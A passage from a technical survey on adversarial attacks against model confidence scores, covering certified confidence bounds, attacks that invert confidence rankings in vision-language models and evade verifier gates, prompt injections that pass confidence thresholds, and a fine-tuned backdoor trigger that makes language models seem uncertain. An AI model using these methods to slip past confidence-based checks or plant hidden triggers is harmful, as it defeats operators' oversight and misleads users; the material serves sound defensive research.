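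The claim that accuracy can rise while the ranking worsens therefore depends on the attack. It holds under AutoAttack, but under PGD the three older methods rank their predictions almost equally well. One likely reason the AUROC is so much higher under AutoAttack than under PGD is that AutoAttack normally returns the original image when it fails to change the label. The correct predictions would then come from unaltered images, which makes them easier to separate from the errors.

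Even a detector with a good AUROC has little usable coverage under attack, because the classifier makes so many errors. With another form of augmentation and a 5% error target, three of the strongest older methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the images under AutoAttack.

EV-AT had an AUGRC of 0.065, averaged over four kinds of augmentation and over normal and attacked images, compared with 0.077 for the best older method. But plain adversarial training had a lower (better) average AUGRC for two of the four augmentations with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, and IKL-AT did better for one with the larger network on CIFAR-100.

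The ablation tests, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, make the source of the gain less clear. EV-AT also uses adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that disturbs the network's weights during training. Without it, AUGRC rose from 0.067 to 0.082, slightly worse than the 0.079 of plain adversarial training in the same setting. But the technique doesn't produce the gain by itself, since adding it to plain adversarial training raised AUGRC to 0.084. Replacing the evidential loss with the usual one also removed most of EV-AT's advantage. The special attack on the evidence seems unnecessary, because an ordinary attack during training gave a slightly lower AUGRC of 0.064.

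EV-AT adds almost no computation to IKL-AT. Training took 363 seconds per pass through the data, or about 20 hours for 200 passes, and each prediction needs only one forward pass. A serious limitation is that none of the tests used a label-preserving confidence attack such as ACE, so the results don't show whether EV-AT would keep its ranking against an attacker who targets that ranking.

### Certified confidence

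Training can make attacks harder, but only a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried. One way to get a proof for a large network is randomised smoothing. In the version from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Moving the image slightly changes the mix of noisy copies only a little, so the vote can't change much either. If at least a share p of the copies vote for the winning class, no change shorter than

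R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.

This certificate covers only the label. A copy that votes "cat" with 51% confidence counts as much as one that votes with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, found that the certified radius had very little correlation with the network's confidence. They therefore average the softmax probabilities over the copies and certify that average. If it is p for some class, a change of length R cannot push it below

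Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

or above the same expression with a plus sign. An average of 0.9 could fall to 0.61 if R equals σ, and to 0.85 if R is a quarter of σ.

The first bound assumes the worst possible spread of scores, in which 90% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0. Kumar and colleagues' main method uses the actual spread. For example, if 99% of the copies score at least 0.8, the average can't fall below 0.73 when R equals σ. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the actual spread gave much stronger certificates.

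The operator can calculate these bounds from the image the system receives. If someone has already altered that image by no more than R, the bounds also limit what the score would have been on the original. Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate needs only one pass, but it covers six mild alterations, not changes an attacker chooses.

These certificates take a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, so at 1,000 forward passes a second, one prediction would take 100 seconds. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) also points out that the network needs special training to cope with the noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, which hides detail and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The certified changes are also small. Even if all 100,000 copies agree on the label, the label certificate reaches only 0.95 at this noise level,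 or about 0.6 of a brightness level per pixel value on a 224-by-224 image.

The guarantee applies to the averaged score, not to the original network's MSP, and it allows a small chance of error from the random sampling. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a certified confidence of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that the prediction is right.

### Certified calibration

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses bounds on individual confidence scores to calculate the most damage an attack could do across a whole set of predictions. It measures the damage by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and the certified Brier score is the highest value that any attack within the certified radius could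 cause.

Once each score has a lower and an upper bound, the worst case is an attack that moves the score of every correct prediction to its lower bound and that of every wrong one to its upper bound, as ACE tries to do. The table applies this to the five predictions used to illustrate ACE, assuming that the certificate limits each score to a change of 0.1.

| Prediction | Confidence | Worst case | Squared difference before | Squared difference in the worst case |
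|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 2, right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3, wrong | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 4, right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 5, wrong | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.22** | **0.30** |

No attack within the radius can raise the Brier score above 0.30. The calculation also requires a certificate for each predicted label, since an attack that changes the label could make a correct prediction wrong. It uses the true labels as well, so the bound applies to a labeled test set, not to new images. If the bounds come from 100,000 noisy copies per image, a test set of 1,000 images takes 100 million forward passes.

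### Whether the guarantees cover the ranking

Limiting the Brier score does not necessarily limit ranking errors. If half the predictions are correct and every confidence is 0.5, the Brier score is 0.25 and confidence can't separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Raising the confidence of only the correct predictions to 0.51 makes the ranking perfect but lowers the Brier score only to 0.245. Kumar and colleagues' certificate doesn't directly cover the ranking either, because it applies to one class score on one image at a time.

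The bounds on individual scores can still yield a guarantee about the ranking. For example, suppose a correct prediction has an averaged confidence of 0.9 and a wrong one has 0.6. If R is a quarter of σ, the first can't fall below 0.85 and the second can't rise above 0.69, so no attack of that size can reverse their order. If R equals σ, the first could fall to 0.61 and the second could rise to 0.90, so their order is no longer guaranteed.

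Counting the pairs whose order is certain gives a lower limit on the AUROC under attack. In the table's worst case, only two of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction keep the right order, so the certified AUROC would be 0.33, compared with 0.83 without an attack. Changes of just 0.1 in each score therefore leave this detector with no useful guarantee, although its Brier score rises only from 0.22 to 0.30.

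## Confidence attacks on vision-language and language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A vision-language model does the same when it answers a question about an image. The model runs a softmax over its whole vocabulary for every token, so no single maximum softmax probability (MSP) covers the answer. Researchers read confidence in four main ways instead:

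- **Token probability.** The usual score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the two tokens of "red bus" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the average is −0.31, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.73.
- **Probes on hidden states.** A small classifier takes the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. It learns this from labelled examples.
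- **Stability.** One version disturbs the activations slightly and measures how much the output changes. Another asks the question several times and checks whether the answers agree.
- **Stated confidence.** The operator asks the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100.

The confidence a language model states can diverge from its internal signals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in a model's activations tracks its accuracy and another, nearly orthogonal direction tracks its stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated confidence did, but still helped predict when the models would abstain.

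### The same answer with the opposite confidence

ACE changes an image classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. In August 2026, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues applied this idea to whole written answers in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They tested four vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about photographs. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they used 500 questions the model answered correctly and 500 it got wrong.

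The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. It lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised its confidence in wrong ones. The researchers then ran the model again on each altered image and excluded the question if the answer changed by even one character. This removed only 41 of 12,000 questions.

The attacks targeted seven confidence scores: the token probability, two probes, a stability score and a variant of it, and two scores intended as defences. Without an attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across 12 combinations of model and questions. Under attack, the median was below 0.09 in every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs were below chance.

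This attacker knew which answers were right. A second version guessed this from the model's confidence, then lowered high confidence and raised low confidence. The researchers tested it on the two scores for which they had separate data to define "confident", and the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 would give 0.20, so a score that is good at finding errors also helps the attacker find them.

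Keeping the answer unchanged fixes only the top token at each step, so the attacker can still change the probabilities of all the others. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack while limiting the shift in the full set of probabilities to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2 at every token. For one of the probes, 62% of the damage remained on average, and its AUROC was still below chance in all 12 combinations. With a limit of 0.05, 36% remained, and on three of the four models the ranking returned towards chance. Part of the damage therefore depends on small shifts in probability among the tokens that the model did not write.

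### Worse than no gate

The study also simulated a gate that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. The threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on normal images and stayed fixed during the attack. In the worst combination, the gate under attack accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

For InternVL3.5-2B on yes-or-no questions, the attack lowered the accuracy of accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%. Accepting every answer would have given 50%, since half the answers in the test were right. After the researchers adjusted the results to each model's normal error rate, the answers the gate accepted were less accurate than the full set of answers in 8 of 12 combinations when the attack targeted the token probability, and in all 12 when it targeted the gate's own score.

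The average AURC over the combinations rose from 0.30 to 0.80. When half the answers are wrong, a random ranking has an AURC of 0.5 and the worst possible ranking about 0.85. The 0.80 applies when the attacker alters every image. If only one image in a thousand came from an attacker, the gate would still help on average, although it might fail on that image.

### Pairs that share an answer

In some of the pairs that AUROC compares, both answers have the same wording, such as a correct "bus" for one photograph and a mistaken "bus" for another. If w is the share of such pairs, the AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

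AUROC = w × (AUROC among pairs with the same answer) + (1 − w) × (AUROC among the other pairs)

The table adds invented answers, and an attack that only partly succeeds, to the earlier example of five predictions.

| Prediction | Answer | Correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bus | right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | bus | right | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | bus | wrong | 0.80 | 0.85 |
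| 4 | car | right | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 5 | van | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In two of the six pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 3), both predictions give the same answer, so w is 1/3. Before the attack, both of these pairs and three of the other four are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6. After the attack, one of the two same-answer pairs and one of the other four are in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3.

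The split is useful because the answer's wording can help to rank only pairs with different answers. If a model is usually right when it answers "car" and often wrong when it answers "van", the words alone help to rank predictions 4 and 5. Two answers of "bus" can be ranked only by their scores. The attacker can reverse such a pair if the ranges of confidence they can reach for the two images overlap. For example, if they can move a correct "bus" anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 and a wrong one between 0.3 and 0.7, they can rank the wrong answer higher by setting the correct one to 0.6 and the wrong one to 0.7. If the wrong one could reach only 0.5, they couldn't reverse the order.

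This explains why one of the 84 scores, from a probe tied to the answer, did not fall below chance. The table compares that probe's results for two models on the yes-or-no questions, where about half of all pairs share an answer.

| | InternVL3.5-2B | Molmo2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with the same answer (w) | 0.498 | 0.525 |
| Same-answer pairs with overlapping ranges | 99.8% | 35.9% |
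| AUROC under attack, same answer | 0.002 | 0.567 |
| AUROC under attack, different answers | 0.002 | 0.467 |
| AUROC under attack, all pairs | 0.002 | 0.520 |

Even the exception is statistically indistinguishable from chance, since the confidence interval around 0.520 includes 0.5. The equation holds for any set of scores, so it can't by itself explain why an attack succeeds. The overlap comes closer to explaining this, but the researchers measured it with the same kind of attack and don't offer it as a way to predict which scores will fail.

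Long answers remove the first kind of pair because no two long answers are identical. With answers of about 25 to 100 tokens, the token probability still fell below chance on all four models. The two probes fell below chance on Gemma and Molmo (0.38 to 0.43) but stayed above it on InternVL and LLaVA (0.58 to 0.62). The researchers checked several explanations for this difference, including model size and answer length, but none fits.

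### Why hardened probes lost information

An obvious defence is to train the probes on attacked images. The researchers tried this with a penalty on changes in the score caused by the attack, and they varied the penalty's strength. On Gemma with yes-or-no questions, the lightest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 on normal images and 0.061 under attack. The setting that did best under attack reached 0.385, still below chance, and lowered the AUROC on normal images to 0.629.

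A probe can only reweight the activations it receives. Suppose one activation separates right answers from wrong ones but is easy for an attacker to change, and the attacker can't change a second one, which is barely related to correctness. Training against the attack shifts weight from the first to the second. In the extreme case, the probe doesn't use the image at all. The study included such a control, using only the question and the answer. Image changes could not affect it, but it was too weak to serve as a gate.

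Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a successful probe must have an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and, on normal images, predict errors better than the answer's wording alone. No probe met both criteria. The closest, on LLaVA, reached an AUROC of 0.536 under attack. The researchers did not retrain the vision-language models, though doing so might produce activations that are both informative and harder for an attack to change.

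### A second model as the judge

An operator could instead give the image, question and answer to a separately trained model, the verifier, and ask whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairings of answering model and verifier. The attacker always had full access to the answering model, and the table shows how the verifier's average AUROC varied with the attacker's access to the verifier.

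| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Its accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Its numerical scores | 0.480 |
| Its internals | 0.287 |

An attacker with no access to the verifier could only reuse images made to fool the answering model. These images reduced an internal score of the answering model to about 0.05, while the verifier stayed above chance but lost more than half of its margin. That margin was small even before the attack, so an operator who switches to a verifier may give up some ability to find ordinary errors.

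The attack that used only accept-or-reject decisions did slightly less damage than the reused images. An attacker with that access could also use the reused images, so the smaller damage reflects a weak search rather than any protection gained by revealing only decisions. The attack failed to flip the answers on which the verifier had been most certain. For the strongest pair, these answers started about seven times as far from the decision boundary as the ones it flipped.

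A secret verifier therefore helps against an attacker who can't query it. It helps much less if the attacker can see its scores, or if it is a public model that the attacker can identify and download.

All of these attacks need access to the answering model's internals and a separate calculation for each image, so they are realistic for models whose weights are public and much less so for models behind a company's interface. A careful viewer would notice some of the changes, which by one measure of perceived difference are about as large as cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it. Heavy JPEG compression shrank the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two thirds. The study did not test methods that compare several answers to the same question.

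### Lowering the confidence a model states

Text has no pixel values to change slightly, so an attacker has to change whole words or characters. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the confidence a model states in its replies, using edits meant to preserve a question's meaning. The attacker sees only these replies, tries different edits and keeps those that lower the stated number.

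They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and questions requiring multi-step reasoning. The models gave their confidence directly, step by step, after writing out their reasoning, or as an average over several sampled answers. The table shows the average results for two of the attacks.

| | Synonyms for the most influential words | Random synonyms, swaps and deletions |
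|---|---|---|
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average fall on those questions | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
| Average fall on all questions | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

Unlike ACE, these attacks often change the model's answer, and confidence fell most on questions where the answer changed. In checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, confidence fell by an average of 4 to 7 points. All four models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

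Averaging several sampled answers did not protect the models. For Llama-3-8B on the questions about misconceptions, the second attack lowered directly stated confidence from 87.1 to 83.1 and averaged confidence from 87.8 to 77.0. Some of the larger drop may be due to chance, because sampled answers vary and the attacker keeps the lowest result.

Stated confidence was fairly stable when nobody was optimising against it, but a useful score should fall when the question becomes unintelligible. The researchers deleted words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most influential. The answers changed more and more often, yet average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even when most of the question was gone.

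Explicit instructions about confidence, by contrast, had a very large effect. Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Llama-3-8B's confidence fell by an average of 10.3 points across all settings and by 29.5 points in the worst case. The average fall for GPT-3.5 was 1.6 points. Paraphrasing the prompt or randomly changing some of its characters gave little protection and also changed the model's confidence on unattacked prompts. Filters usually missed a more natural-sounding version of the string.

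An attacker who wants to change a model's answer can also ask it for a confidence score. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses this score as feedback in a search for edits to the input that work, which is useful when the model's probabilities are hidden.

### Text that raises confidence

Obadinma and Zhu studied only attacks that lower confidence. An attacker may also be able to keep a language model confident in a wrong answer just by writing that the answer is certain. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested this on three language models that classify texts. The attack used prompt injection, adding a note to the text that told the model which category to choose. When the note also claimed certainty, 99% to 100% of the successful hijacks passed the confidence gate in the main test, and 95% to 100% in a larger one.

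The hijacked texts still tended to have lower confidence than normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78 for telling the two apart. Even with such an AUROC, a gate can miss every hijacked text. For example, if most normal texts have a confidence of 99% and the operator flags only texts below 80% to keep false alarms rare, hijacked texts at 95% will all pass, even though they rank below most normal texts.

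*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) found a similar problem in models that choose actions based on a page's contents. When an attacker planted false evidence in the page, the models were right 36.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 76.0%. Some wrong actions passed even a strict confidence threshold.

An attacker's instruction doesn't have to mention a particular answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, compared 19 confidence scores on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems. They added earlier chat messages, typing errors, or a prompt telling the model to answer confidently and without hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, an automated search chose the wording of this prompt.

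Chat history and typing errors did little harm to most scores. The confident prompt made scores noticeably worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, especially scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores that compare several sampled answers were less affected. This is encouraging for the methods the vision-language study left out, but a general prompt is a much weaker test than an attack designed to make all the samples agree on a wrong answer.

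The study also shows that a threshold can miss its target even without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers to trivia questions, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For average token probability, the gap was 3 percentage points when they set the threshold on other trivia questions and 10 points when they set it on mathematics problems. For stated confidence, the gaps were 17 and 28 points. Stated confidence is usually high, which may explain why no threshold comes close to the target.

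Combining scores helped on normal questions. On GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers, the best single score reached 0.77, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Putting all the scores on a common scale and averaging them raised this to 0.83. The researchers did not report whether the combination resisted the confident prompt.

### A hidden trigger for uncertainty

Someone who fine-tunes a language model can build the manipulation into its weights, as with the poisoned image classifiers. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions contained a trigger, which could be a short string, a slight rewording or a Shakespearean style. On those questions, training made the options' probabilities more equal while keeping the model's original answer the most probable. On the others, it preserved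 the model's normal behaviour.

Suppose a model gives one of six options a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.02 each. With the trigger, it might give the same option 0.20 and the others 0.16 each. The answer is unchanged, but the entropy rises from 0.49 to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. An operator who relies on the score would discard a good answer.

With the short string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. Zeng and colleagues measured how often entropy increased by any amount and how often conformal prediction returned a larger set of possible answers, then reported the lower of the two rates. These results are weaker than they sound because neither measure requires an answer's confidence to fall below a particular threshold.

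The backdoor mostly carried over to new situations. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its success rate stayed at 100% on three models and fell to 76.8% on Mistral-7B. On biomedical questions, the rate was 57.2% on Mistral-7B and stayed high on the other three.

Defences did little to protect Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning it on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and a filter that deletes unusual words lowered it only to 98%. Removing the 20% of weights closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, where an attacker can easily aim for equal probabilities across the options. For free-form answers, an attacker would first have to decide what uncertainty should look like, since many wordings can express the same answer.
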